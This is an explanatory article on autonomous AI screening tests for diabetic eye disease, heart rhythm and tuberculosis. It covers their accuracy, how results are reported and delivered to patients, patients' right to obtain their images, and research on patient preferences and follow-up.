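# Autonomous AI medical screening: what patients are told and how they can get a human review

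## Screening tests read by software alone

Autonomous medical screening uses software to analyse an image or trace recorded by a camera or sensor. The software issues a result, such as "more than mild diabetic retinopathy detected", before any person has examined the recording. US doctors' offices have had such a test for diabetic eye disease since 2018. Consumers check their own heart rhythm in a similar way with a watch or pocket recorder, and some tuberculosis programmes use software instead of a human reader for chest X-rays.

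### Screening and its accuracy

Screening means offering a test to people without symptoms of a disease to find those likely enough to have it that they need a closer examination. Diagnosis usually starts from a complaint, such as blurred vision, and a clinician looks for the cause using the patient's history and any further tests that seem useful. A positive screening result is therefore a reason to investigate and does not establish that the person is ill. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices in the United States, requires makers of autonomous eye tests to warn on the label that the device gives "a screening diagnosis only" and that follow-up care is critical. The software consultancy Innolitics reproduces the rules in *PIB · Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device*.

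Some countries run screening as an organised programme, with a register of eligible people and a route to treatment. England's diabetic eye programme screened 2.2 million people in 2017–18, about 83% of those it invited, and up to three trained human graders examined each set of photographs, according to a review in Retinal Physician, a journal for eye specialists. The United States has no such national programme, and fewer than two-thirds of American adults with diabetes have eye examinations as recommended. Software can increase the number of people tested without increasing the number of specialists who can treat them. The Retinal Physician review cites the Wilson and Jungner criteria, long-standing conditions for screening, under which facilities to diagnose and treat a disease should exist before anyone screens for it.

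A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. In July 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared iPredict-DR, an eye test from iHealthScreen, and published a summary of a trial whose main analysis covered 871 adults with diabetes. Expert graders used more detailed images to determine who had the disease.

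| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software positive | 184 | 54 | 238 |
| Software negative | 31 | 602 | 633 |
| Total | 215 | 656 | 871 |

The software gave a positive result to 184 of the 215 people counted as diseased, a sensitivity of 85.6%, and a negative result to 602 of the 656 counted as free of the disease, a specificity of 91.8%. The analysts counted people as diseased when the graders could not read their reference images, so the 215 may include some healthy people. Patients are likely to want to know how far to believe their result, which is what predictive values measure. Of the 238 people with a positive result, 184 had the disease, a positive predictive value of 77.3%. Of the 633 with a negative result, 602 were free of it, a negative predictive value of 95.1%.

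Predictive value depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. If *p* is the share who have it, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

In the trial, almost 25% of participants had the disease. Suppose a clinic uses the same software on 1,000 people, of whom only 50 have the disease, and that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The software flags about 43 of the 50 people with the disease and about 78 of the 950 without it. Only about 35% of the positive results (about 43 of 121) are correct, so a patient who tests positive probably does not have the disease. More than 99% of the negative results are correct.

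Products for the same task also differ widely in accuracy. Researchers ran eight European-certified eye-screening systems on 201,438 screening visits in north-east London. According to Retinal Physician, the systems wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of the visits in which the patient had no visible retinopathy. Their sensitivity for disease serious enough to refer ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%.

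### Software that assists and software that replaces

Most medical AI does not work alone. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the CPT codes that US clinics use to bill insurers, and its *CPT Appendix S* classifies software by the role its output plays in care. The AMA introduced this taxonomy in 2021, when the code set contained one AI code. Its editorial panel had accepted 43 by the time it revised the definitions in May 2026, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. Physicians had asked, among other things, for clearer guidance on when they must interpret an output themselves.

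Assistive software presents clinically relevant data without drawing a conclusion, so a physician or other qualified professional must interpret the data and write the report. Augmentative software also computes a derived parameter, such as a risk score or disease grade, but offers no independent conclusion. The parameter must be more than a sum or average of the inputs. Autonomous software derives parameters and generates a clinically meaningful interpretation with no professional involved at the time. The AMA calls reporting of the derived parameters "essential for transparency and explainability" at every autonomous level.

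There are three such levels, and they differ in what happens after the software has reached its conclusion.

| Level | What the output does | What a professional does |
|---|---|---|
| I | Recommends a diagnosis or a specific step in care | Uses judgment to carry out the recommendation or reject it |
| II | Recommends a step that is about to take effect | Has a reasonable chance to cancel it beforehand, e.g. after an alert |
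| III | Starts the step automatically | Oversees performance over time and intervenes to stop the step if necessary |

The AMA does not assign any named product to a level in the appendix. An eye test that recommends referral to a specialist and leaves the clinic to arrange it seems to fit Level I. A program that adjusted a patient's insulin dose unless a doctor intervened would be closer to Level III.

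All of these safeguards concern the action that follows a reading. A family doctor can decline to refer a patient whom the software has flagged, but many family doctors are not trained to examine the retinal photograph and grade it again. The taxonomy assigns patients no role at any level. The AMA does not specify who may cancel the impending step at Level II, which leaves room for a patient to do so, but the AMA introduces all three levels as degrees of involvement by physicians and other professionals. The omission is perhaps unsurprising in a document meant to help applicants word billing codes, but it means that a test can meet the AMA's description of autonomous software without giving the patient any way to question the result.

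Software can perform the same medical task alone or only with human review, depending on what a regulator has authorised. Saudi Arabia's regulator has authorised SAARIA, a program that analyses retinal images for diabetic retinopathy, only as a support tool. Health professionals there must review and validate its outputs, according to Arab News' *SFDA approves Saudi-developed AI-enabled medical software for dental and ophthalmic diagnosis*.

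### Where software reads alone

Diabetic eye screening is the most established use of autonomous AI tests in US clinics. Diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can become serious before the patient notices any loss of sight. US autonomous tests check for more-than-mild diabetic retinopathy, the level that triggers referral to an eye specialist. The FDA's *TPLC* database defines these tests as prescription devices, so patients get tested through a clinic and cannot simply buy the device themselves.

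Four companies have FDA authorisation for such a test, and the dates that Innolitics lists show a slow accumulation:

- IDx, now Digital Diagnostics, received the first authorisation in April 2018, after a trial in 900 primary-care patients. The company now sells the test as LumineticsCore.
- Eyenuk followed in August 2020 with EyeArt, which also reports retinopathy severe enough to threaten sight, as the American Academy of Ophthalmology noted.
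- AEYE Health obtained clearance for AEYE-DS in November 2022. The company later announced the first clearance of a fully autonomous test for use with a handheld camera, which Retinal Physician's *FDA Clears AI Device for Portable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* covered.
- iHealthScreen joined them in July 2026 with iPredict-DR. Counts of three makers date from before this clearance.

British programmes have instead combined software with human graders. In the UK studies that Retinal Physician reviews, software screened the photographs first, then human graders examined every case it flagged and a proportion of those it cleared. Under that arrangement, no person checks most negative results. Scotland adopted automated triage in 2011, but few other national programmes have followed.

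Consumer heart-rhythm recorders give the software's result directly to the user. With Apple's watch or AliveCor's KardiaMobile, a person touches the electrodes for about half a minute while the device records an electrocardiogram, a trace of the heart's electrical activity. An app then classifies the trace, for example as normal or as possible atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. No clinic has to order the recording. This is screening only in a loose sense, since nobody has invited the user or arranged follow-up, and the user may be the only person who ever sees the result.

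Tuberculosis screening relies on software because many of the places with the most tuberculosis have too few people who can read an X-ray. In 2021 the World Health Organization issued a conditional recommendation that programmes may use computer-aided detection software in place of human readers for digital chest X-rays, both in screening and in sorting patients who already have symptoms. The recommendation covers people aged 15 and over, and the organisation rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

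The software typically gives each X-ray a score for signs of tuberculosis, and the programme's managers choose the score above which a person gets a laboratory test, usually of sputum. A lower threshold catches more cases but sends more healthy people for testing. The accuracy of the screening therefore depends partly on how the managers weigh missed cases against the price of laboratory tests. The laboratory test is an independent check on the software, but people with low scores generally do not get one. Software built to find tuberculosis may also miss a tumour that a radiologist would have noticed on the same X-ray.

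In US radiology, software does not yet appear to read images on its own. The American College of Radiology, the radiologists' professional body, tells patients in its handout *Patient-Friendly AI-Generated Summaries of Radiology Reports* that no FDA-authorised device interprets radiology images without a doctor. Retinal photographs and heart traces are not radiology images, so the tests described above do not contradict this. Radiology accounted for 1,094 of the 1,430 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, and if the College is right, none of those 1,094 interprets an image without a doctor.

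The College has a professional interest in the matter and its handout is undated, but news from late 2026 is consistent with what the handout tells patients. Aidoc's First Read drafts the text of chest X-ray reports but leaves final approval to a radiologist, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI*. In November the imaging company Sectra (2026) announced a demonstration of autonomous chest X-ray analysis and described FDA clearance as "being planned for selected applications". No credible report of a US clearance for stand-alone reading had appeared by early December. Europe is ahead of the US if Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, is right that Vara's September 2026 certification allows its software to report normal breast-screening exams without a radiologist.

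### From recording to result

A screening test has up to five steps: capture, a quality check, the software's result, delivery of that result and, in some cases, review. The sequence is clearest in the eye tests.

Taking the photographs requires little expertise. For iPredict-DR, a clinician or healthcare assistant with at most half an hour of training photographs each eye twice and uploads the images to the company's server. One photograph is centred on the macula (the area of sharpest vision) and the other on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The clearance covers the software's use with only one model of camera.

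The software checks image quality before it looks for disease. If an image is too poor to give a result, it is ungradable, and the operator receives advice on how to take a better one. If that fails, iPredict-DR recommends seeing an eye care professional because of insufficient image quality, even though it has found no sign of disease. According to the FDA summary, this check stopped only 8 of 871 people in the trial. Image quality can be a much bigger problem in ordinary clinics. In a Thai study of a different system, where staff worked with poor lighting and unreliable connections, the software rejected between 8% and 39% of images, according to Retinal Physician.

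If the images are gradable, the software assesses each eye separately, and disease in either eye makes the result positive. iPredict-DR quickly sends the clinic's computer a PDF report with the result and a referral recommendation, and EyeArt returns a result in less than a minute. Head Topics' *New Hampshire FQHC Deploys AI for Diabetes Eye Screening* describes a rural community health centre that began using LumineticsCore in December 2026. Staff there photograph the eye during a routine appointment, get the result immediately, and refer patients with signs of disease to a volunteer ophthalmologist.

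That referral leads to a new examination of the eye. In a review, a person instead examines the same photographs or trace that the software read. The reviewer may be a clinician licensed to diagnose, or a technician trained to grade images and describe findings but not to diagnose independently. In some programmes staff review results routinely, which is known as an overread; in others, a review happens only if the patient asks for one. The difference between a referral and a review matters most after a negative result, because the patient gets no referral, and without a review perhaps nobody will look at the photographs.

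## What a patient's result can show

Results from autonomous tests range from a single line of text to a recording that a doctor could read independently. A complete result would have eight parts: the verdict, the recommended next step, any values calculated from the recording, the image or trace itself, marks showing where the software found something, the outcome of the quality check, the limits of the test, and a statement that no clinician has read the recording. Patients can follow a recommended next step without medical knowledge, but a retinal photograph is useful mainly to someone trained to read it.

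### An eye test and a heart recorder compared

IDx-DR, which Digital Diagnostics now sells as LumineticsCore, has three possible outputs, listed in the FDA documents for a 2022 version (reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*). If the software detects more-than-mild diabetic retinopathy, the advice is to refer the patient to an eye care professional. If it does not, the advice is to screen again in 12 months. The third output is "insufficient image quality", in which case the report gives no diagnostic result.

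AliveCor's pocket heart recorder, KardiaMobile, labels a recording as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, bradycardia (a slow heartbeat) or tachycardia (a fast one). The app also displays the trace, whatever the result. According to AliveCor's summary for its January 2020 clearance, in Innolitics' *KardiaMobile, KardiaStation*, users can email the recording as a PDF for a physician to evaluate independently.

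| | IDx-DR | KardiaMobile |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | More-than-mild retinopathy detected or not detected | Normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, slow or fast heartbeat |
| Next step | Referral, or another test in 12 months | General guidance in the app and manual |
| Derived parameters | None beyond the referral category | Heart rate |
| Image or trace | Not among the listed outputs | Shown in the app and available as a PDF |
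| If the software cannot decide | "Insufficient image quality" | A separate output for poor recordings and for rhythms it cannot classify |

In atrial fibrillation, the gaps between heartbeats vary irregularly and the small wave that normally comes before each beat disappears. A cardiologist who doubts the result can look for both signs in the PDF and overrule the label. A doctor who doubts an eye test result but has received only the words "not detected" must obtain the photographs or do a new examination.

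### The verdict and the next step

A screening result often covers less than the patient assumes. IDx-DR reports "not detected" for people with mild retinopathy as well as people with healthy retinas, because it is designed to detect only more-than-mild disease. A patient who takes a correct "not detected" result to mean "no eye damage" may therefore be mistaken.

IDx-DR attaches the same recommended next step to every result in a category, so the recommendation is not personal advice. The 2022 documents note that the software needs only the photographs. It therefore doesn't take into account the patient's symptoms, how long they have had diabetes, or how well they control it. Someone whose sight has become blurred should not wait 12 months because of a negative result, and a doctor who knows the patient can shorten the interval.

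Repeating the test is a weak way to check the result. The FDA's 2018 decision, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, describes a small study in which different operators, using two cameras, took ten sets of photographs of each of 24 people. The software gave consistent results for 23 of them. The other person had nine negative results and one positive. Consistency is desirable, but it also means that if the software wrongly clears someone once, it will probably do so again.

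### Scores and other derived parameters

A screening result usually depends on a score and a threshold. In tuberculosis screening, for example, a clinic might send everyone whose chest X-ray scores 60 or more out of 100 for a sputum test. People who score 3 and 59 would both receive a negative result, but the person who scored 59 has a much better reason to ask for the sputum test, especially after weeks of coughing. That person would have been sent for one automatically at a clinic with a threshold of 50. If the report leaves out the score and the threshold, neither the patient nor an outside doctor can tell how close the decision was.

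When screening software works autonomously, no physician is there to answer questions about its conclusion, so a score or grade may be the only visible step between the recording and that conclusion. This helps explain why the AMA's 2026 taxonomy calls reporting derived parameters such as these "essential" for autonomous software. According to the AMA, the 2026 revision also formally defined the term "derived parameters".

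However, the taxonomy may not help patients much. The AMA wrote it for billing codes and does not tell clinics what to put in a patient's report. A disease grade counts as a derived parameter, so a test that reports only "more than mild" or "not more than mild" could arguably meet the AMA's expectation and leave the patient in the example no better off.

Scores can mislead too. A score of 59 does not mean a 59% chance of disease unless someone has calibrated it, i.e. checked how many people with that score turn out to be ill. Even then, the figure changes with how common the disease is, just as predictive values do. If the disease looks the same in the trial and in the clinic, the odds convert as follows:

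odds in the clinic = odds in the trial × [*c* / (1 − *c*)] ÷ [*t* / (1 − *t*)],

where *c* is the share of people with the disease in the clinic and *t* is the share in the trial. Take a score that meant a 50% chance of disease (odds of 1) in a trial where a quarter of the participants were ill. In a clinic where only 5% are ill, the odds fall to about 0.16, which is a chance of about 14%. A patient who saw "50%" on the page would be far more worried than the evidence justifies.

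### The image or trace

The recording is the most valuable part of the result for anyone who wants a second opinion. Most patients cannot interpret a retinal photograph, but they can give it to someone who can. That reader would want the original full-resolution files, each labeled with the date and which eye it shows. A small picture pasted into a report may not show the tiny spots that the grade depends on.

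A reviewer who rereads the same recording can correct the software's mistakes but cannot see what the camera or electrodes failed to capture. IDx-DR uses two photographs of each eye, each with a 45-degree field of view, which leave out much of the outer part of the retina. Ordinary photographs also show swelling poorly. In the 2018 trial, optical coherence tomography, a scan that measures retinal thickness, found swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 participants. IDx-DR flagged 16 of them. An eye specialist who looked only at the photographs might also have missed some of the other three.

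KardiaMobile's trace is similarly limited because it records a single channel, which shows the heart's electrical activity from one direction, while a standard hospital electrocardiogram has twelve leads. Neither a normal rhythm label nor a cardiologist's review of the PDF can therefore rule out a heart attack. Users may also mistake noise from hand movement for something alarming.

### Marked findings and heat maps

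Software can mark an image in two ways that look alike but mean different things. It can mark a specific finding, for example by circling a spot and labelling it "haemorrhage", which an eye doctor can check against the photograph. It can also produce a heat map, which colours the areas that seem to have contributed most to the result. The colours come from an additional calculation, and different methods can produce different maps for the same result.

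A red patch on a heat map could mark bleeding, a harmless reflection or dust on the lens, and the map does not show which. One way to test whether that area explains the result is to cover it in the photograph and run the software again. If the score barely changes, the area probably had little effect. The test is imperfect because a blank square is unlike anything in a normal retina and could distort the score.

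Another test is to scramble what the software has learned and draw the map again. A faithful map should change drastically, because the software can no longer recognise anything. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Julius Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) applied this test to general image-recognition programs and found that some popular methods still produced much the same map. Those methods were largely tracing edges in the image. Their maps looked plausible because edges often coincide with the objects people expect to see highlighted.

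Patients can't run either test, so a heat map printed on its own is of no use to them, however persuasive it looks. It is more useful when printed beside the original photograph and labelled with the software's suspected finding, because a doctor can then check for that finding. Heat maps help least with false negatives, because a map is unlikely to highlight a haemorrhage that the software missed.

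IDx-DR may be able to show more than it reports. The FDA's 2018 summary describes a design that can analyse the disease features that matter to a retina specialist. Marks for these features would give an outside doctor a starting point, but the 2022 documents do not list them among the outputs.

### When the software cannot give a result

The 2018 trial of IDx-DR gave no evidence that an ungradable result is reassuring, though patients could easily take one for a technical fault with no medical meaning. In the trial, 38 people got an insufficient-quality result even though the expert graders could read their reference images. Ten of the 38 (26%) had more-than-mild retinopathy, about the same share as among participants whose photographs the software could analyse (24%). The group of 38 is small, however.

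According to the FDA's warnings for IDx-DR, a patient who gets no result even after staff have widened their pupils with drops may have sight-threatening retinopathy or another problem, such as a cataract, and should see an eye care provider. When repeated attempts have failed, the 2022 version's report states that the image quality was insufficient, but the clinic's screen displays "exam completed". Staff who see only the screen might tell the patient that everything was done.

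KardiaMobile can give an inconclusive result because the recording is too noisy or because the heart has an abnormal rhythm that the software cannot classify. If the recording is too noisy, the user should sit still and try again. The trace can help a doctor tell which cause is responsible.

Whether an image counts as gradable also depends on the software version. For the 2022 update, Digital Diagnostics replaced the part of IDx-DR that judges image quality and re-ran the software on data from 850 trial participants. The share of final submissions that produced a result fell from 96.35% to 95.18%, while sensitivity and specificity each rose by less than one percentage point. These differences are small, but some patients would get a result from one version and not the other. The updated software also sends its version number to the clinic's screen, and the clinic could easily copy it into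 the patient's report.

### Limits of the test, and what US labels must say

A test result can be wrong, and it covers only the diseases that the test looks for. In the 2018 trial of IDx-DR, 173 of 238 positive results (72.7%) and 556 of 581 negative results (95.7%) were correct. IDx-DR missed 25 people with more-than-mild retinopathy, but it identified everyone at level 43 or above on the graders' severity scale, where the threshold for a positive result was 35. The FDA warns that the software does not detect glaucoma, for which people with diabetes may be at higher risk.

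Makers must disclose most of this, but to the clinic. The FDA's special controls, conditions that every device of a given type must meet, require the labelling of retinal diagnostic software to include the following, according to eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*:

- instructions for use, including how to obtain good images and how the user's training affects performance
- the type of image used, what the device outputs to the user, and whether that output is qualitative or quantitative
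- warnings about factors that affect image quality
- warnings that the device gives only a screening diagnosis, is not for other diseases and does not treat the disease
- a summary of clinical performance for each output, with confidence intervals (the range of values that fits the trial data)
- a summary of the clinical testing, including the patients and the clinics involved.

The "user" here is the clinic. The only information in the labelling that must be passed on to the patient is the advice to get follow-up care. The special controls do not require a patient leaflet or specify what the patient's report must contain. A maker can meet them with a device that outputs two categories, provided the manual states what those categories are. The maker does not have to supply a score, the photographs or a notice that no clinician has looked at the images. Other laws may still require clinics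 to disclose the use of AI.

KardiaMobile had to meet a different standard because patients operate it themselves. The special controls for over-the-counter heart software require tests showing that users can interpret the output correctly and understand when to seek medical care. The labelling must explain what the device measures and how to interpret any results. AliveCor reported a usability study in which lay users understood the output and knew when to seek care regardless of it. The eye-test rules require usability testing of whether training helps staff operate the device, but not of whether patients can understand the result. IDx's 2018 application included no specific information on patients' perspectives.

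The FDA's warnings for IDx-DR go somewhat further than the general rule. Under them, patients should learn that the software analyses their images to determine whether they need a further examination. In the same passage, the FDA tells physicians to "review IDx-DR results", which could mislead a patient who hears about it, because a family doctor can do this by reading the software's report without looking at the retina. A clear statement would mention the photographs, e.g. "No doctor or technician has looked at your photographs."

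The app for AliveCor's KardiaMobile used to withhold a new customer's first recording until a board-certified cardiologist had reviewed it. AliveCor asked to drop this step to make it easier for people to start using the device and to improve its "operational efficiency". It argued that this added no risk, since the cardiologist had interpreted only one recording per customer. The argument is reasonable for later recordings, but after the change a customer could use the device for years without any clinician seeing a recording.

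### Obtaining the stored images and report

US patients can often get more information than the clinic gives them. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main federal law on medical privacy, gives patients a right to inspect and copy the records that a health care provider keeps and uses to make decisions about them. This right normally covers retinal photographs and the software's report if the clinic has kept them, even on a contractor's server. The clinic has 30 days to respond and can extend the deadline once by up to 30 more. It may charge a reasonable fee, and it must provide the copy in the format the patient asks for if it can readily do so.

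It is best to ask for the original image files and the complete software report, because a patient who asks for "my results" may get only the sentence they have already seen. Patients may see the report sooner through an online portal, but the portal may not include the photographs.

The HIPAA right of access covers only information that exists. The clinic does not have to recreate a score that the software discarded, create a heat map, or write an explanation. The right also excludes records that nobody uses to make decisions about patients, such as some quality-control data. This makes it unclear whether the right covers a maker's technical logs. According to the 2018 summary, IDx-DR's server records information about each transaction, but a company could argue that such a log serves only to keep the system running. HIPAA also does not entitle patients to have anyone interpret the files.

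HIPAA generally does not bind a company that sells a heart recorder directly to consumers, because the law applies to health care providers, insurers and the firms that work for them. This matters less for KardiaMobile's traces because the app stores them in the user's own account.

### What patients want to be told

Most patients in the available research want to know about AI, but the research mainly concerns software that helps a doctor. McGhee, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, surveyed 226 people who were about to have a CT or MRI scan at a single US centre. About 91% agreed that they should receive the AI's result if a doctor had applied AI to their images. When asked what should be standard care, 87.9% chose an option in which the doctor discloses the use of AI, provides its result and explains any difference in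 interpretation. (The abstract gives 89.1%, but the answers in the survey's table add up to the larger total behind the lower figure.)

The wording probably inflated some of this support. In the standard-care question, every alternative to full disclosure except "other" had the doctor "hide" the AI result, and McGhee and colleagues acknowledge that this word may have influenced the answers. Another question asked how doctors should proceed if they disagree with the AI. Both specific answers involved keeping the AI result from the patient, and about half the respondents chose one of them. The other half chose "other", and many wrote that they wanted to know the result. The researchers also did not record how many people declined to take part. The preference for disclosure seems real, but its exact size is uncertain.

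When asked about autonomous reading, 65.6% of respondents said they would not accept a screening exam assessed only by AI, and 15.1% said they would. For patients who would refuse, the statement that no clinician has read the images could be the most important line on the page, because it might change whether they accept the test. It would be most useful to them before the test.

Smaller studies give a better idea of what patients want to know. *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Foresman, Biro and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour session with 17 patients and family members. Participants wanted the software's accuracy given as a percentage, and one wanted to know whether a given finding had come from the AI. On average, they rated their comfort at 4.00 out of 5 for AI that helped a radiologist find a slipped disc, and 1.68 for a virtual human that delivered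 a diagnosis without the physician present. The scenarios differed in several ways, so the gap does not show how much the physician's absence mattered.

Patients differ on whether they want to be told about AI. *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews and focus groups with 16 patients in Liège, Belgium. One compared the doctor to a plumber, whose tools don't interest the customer, while another wanted to know when AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. Some of the physicians in the study worried that disclosure would confuse patients or make them anxious, particularly if the software had flagged something the doctor considered irrelevant. The plumber comparison depends on trusting the plumber, so it works less well when AI does the test alone. Patients who see no need to hear about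 their doctor's software might feel differently about such a test.

The wording of a disclosure can slightly affect how satisfied patients are with a message. For *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025), Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues showed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system replies to questions from imaginary patients. A physician or an AI had written each reply, and the researchers randomly varied whether they named a human author, an AI or nobody. Satisfaction was 0.13 points lower on a five-point scale when they named an AI than when they named a human, regardless of who had written the reply. But 78% were still satisfied with the replies that carried an AI disclosure, compared with 82% for a human one.

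The researchers then asked participants to rank five possible disclosures, and 893 did so. The shortest, "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools," was ranked first most often, by 33% of them. Cavalier and colleagues interpret this as a preference for brevity. That may be right, but two-thirds of the participants ranked a different version first, and the shortest one also names a doctor as the author. A notice about an autonomous test could not truthfully include that reassurance. The experiment supports using a short notice, but it does not show how patients would react to one saying that no doctor was involved.

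### A sample result

The page below is for a negative result, the kind a patient is least likely to question. It starts with a notice, in two short sentences, about who read the photographs. The accuracy figures come from IDx-DR's 2018 trial. The rest is fictional, including the scores and the marked spot, which IDx-DR does not report.

**Your diabetic eye screening result**

| | |
|---|---|
| **Who read your photographs** | Software read them. No doctor or technician has looked at them. |
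| **Result** | The software did not detect more-than-mild diabetic retinopathy (damage to the back of the eye) in either eye. You may still have mild damage. |
| **What to do next** | Have this test again in 12 months. If your sight is blurred or has changed, contact an eye doctor now, whatever this result says. |
| **Software score** | Right eye 31, left eye 12, on a scale from 0 to 100. We refer patients who score 50 or more in either eye. The score is not your percentage chance of having the disease. |
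| **Photographs** | We have attached two photographs of each eye at full size. Another eye specialist can examine them. |
| **Marked findings** | Right eye: one small spot, circled on the attached copy. It may be a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, an early sign of diabetic damage. The software can miss other spots. |
| **Photograph quality** | All four photographs were clear enough for the software to read. |
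| **How often this result is wrong** | In a trial, 581 people received a negative result. Of these, 25 did have more-than-mild retinopathy. |
| **What this test does not check** | Glaucoma, cataracts and other eye diseases. You still need regular eye examinations for these. |
| **Copies and questions** | Call the clinic for copies of your files or to ask whether a person can check your photographs. Have this page with you, as it shows the test date and software version. |

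Date of test: [date]. Software and version: [name and number]. Clinic telephone: [number].

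## When the result arrives and whether patients act on it

In the ACCESS trial in Baltimore, the screening software IDx-DR returned a result within 60 seconds of receiving the photographs (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*). Patients may still wait days to hear their result, because the clinic or screening programme decides how to pass it on. Those with a positive result must then see an eye specialist, and many never do.

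### Four delivery routes

| Route | Who sees the result first | Who answers questions | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the room | Clinic staff, often the camera operator | The same staff, or the doctor if the patient sees one that day | Minutes |
| Patient portal | Whoever logs in first, patient or clinician | The clinic, by message, telephone or at the next visit | Minutes to days |
| Phone app | The user | Nobody, unless the user contacts a clinician | Seconds |
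| Programme letter | The programme's staff | The programme's telephone line or the family doctor | Days to weeks |

When staff give the result in the room, the patient can ask about it right away, though a camera operator with half an hour's training may not know the answer. Staff can also begin follow-up before the patient goes home. Tran, Estevez and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 18 studies of eye-screening software. In one of them, the immediate result let staff take a second kind of retinal scan during the same consultation and, where appropriate, arrange a telehealth appointment.

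A portal makes the report available to the patient and the clinic at about the same time, but neither has to open it. A patient who reads it on a Friday evening may have nobody to ask until Monday.

Screening by phone app may not involve a clinic. *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation* (Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues, 2019) enrolled 419,297 Apple Watch users. The watch checked their pulse in the background and alerted 2,161 of them to possible atrial fibrillation. Of the 1,376 who returned a survey 90 days later, 57% had contacted a health care provider outside the study. People who ignored the alert were probably less likely to return the survey, so the share among everyone alerted may be lower.

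England's eye-screening programme posts results to the patient and the family doctor. Because the programme keeps a register, its staff can see who has not attended and write again. A single clinic that sends a letter may have no such system. In *Factors associated with loss to follow-up after point-of-care diabetic retinopathy examination*, Bonilla-Escobar, Atta and colleagues (2026) studied 3,121 screenings in Pennsylvania after which the patient should have seen an eye care provider. Ophthalmologists, not software, had read the photographs. When staff contacted the patient only by letter, 19.1% of the screenings led to a visit within six months, compared with 37.3% when they only telephoned. But after allowing for delay and other differences, the researchers found no clear effect of the contact method.

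### One clinic visit, three results

Suppose three people with diabetes have their eyes photographed at a family doctor's clinic on the same morning. The software flags the first, clears the second and cannot read the third's photographs.

The first patient has the most steps ahead of her. Someone has to tell her the result, the clinic has to send a referral, the specialist's office has to offer an appointment, and she has to go. She may have no symptoms, and going may mean losing a day's pay. If the specialist's office never reports back, the family doctor might not notice that she didn't attend. Tran and colleagues mention a study in which paper records made it hard to track referrals. Some patients still miss follow-up after good communication. In ACCESS, staff told participants about a positive result immediately and explained what to do next, yet 9 of the 25 who tested positive had not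 seen an eye care provider six months later.

The second patient should return in 12 months. The United States has no national register for inviting patients back, so he depends on the clinic's reminders or his own memory. If his result is wrong, next year's test may be the first chance to discover the error. Staff can also overstate a negative result. Under the ACCESS protocol, they told participants who tested negative that the exam was normal, although these participants could still have mild damage.

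The third patient can have drops to widen her pupils and then be photographed again. One US primary care service did this whenever the software could not grade the first photographs, according to *Diabetic retinopathy telemedicine outcomes with artificial intelligence based image analysis* (Digital Diagnostics' copy of the abstract). Tran and colleagues report that, without drops, the software there could grade the images of only 580 of 1,052 patients. Drops blur vision for several hours, so a patient who has driven to the clinic might refuse them. A clinic can also send the photographs to a human reader, as the Stanford network does according to Byers Eye Institute's *Tele-EyeCare*, but the patient then goes home without a result.

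If neither option works, she also needs a referral, but being told that her photographs were unreadable gives her little reason to take time off work for the visit. In Pennsylvania, 28.2% of screenings with unreadable or missing images led to an eye care visit, compared with 33.0% of other screenings. This difference could be due to chance.

### Whether a faster result brings more patients to a specialist

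*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) pooled six studies that compared AI screening with the usual route to an eye specialist. Patients in the AI groups were 1.89 times as likely to attend (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). The results varied so much between studies that the average is not very informative, and Leigh and colleagues rate the evidence as low-certainty.

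| Study | Design | What the comparison group received | Attended: AI vs comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda (RAIDERS) | Randomised | The result 3–5 days later, after human grading | 51.5% vs 39.6% |
| Baltimore, ages 8–21 (ACCESS) | Randomised | Advice to book an eye exam | 64% vs 22% |
| Stanford network | Comparison of successive periods | Human grading, up to 7 days | 35.5% vs 12.0% |
| US primary care | Comparison with earlier patients | Routine referral | 55.4% vs 18.7% |
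| China | Six weeks of each method in turn | Human grading | 77.8% vs 58.4% |
| Thailand | Alternate weeks | Human grading by nurses | 89.1% vs 70.9% or 77.3% |

(Leigh and colleagues give both figures for the Thai comparison group.)

Faster results usually came with other changes. Staff in the US primary care study telephoned patients to schedule their appointments, the Thai system sent text reminders, and the Chinese patients received treatment advice with their result. To isolate the effect of speed, researchers would have to give two randomly chosen groups the same result, from the same reader and in the same way, at different times.

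RAIDERS, the Rwandan trial, comes closest to isolating the effect of timing. Software read everyone's photographs, and the researchers randomised the 275 adults it flagged. One group got a colour-coded report immediately, while the other heard by text message and telephone after human graders had examined the photographs. Because the same software selected both groups, the gap of 12 percentage points is unlikely to come from a difference in how ill they were. It could still come partly from the printed report and the face-to-face conversation, or from getting a result from software instead of a person.

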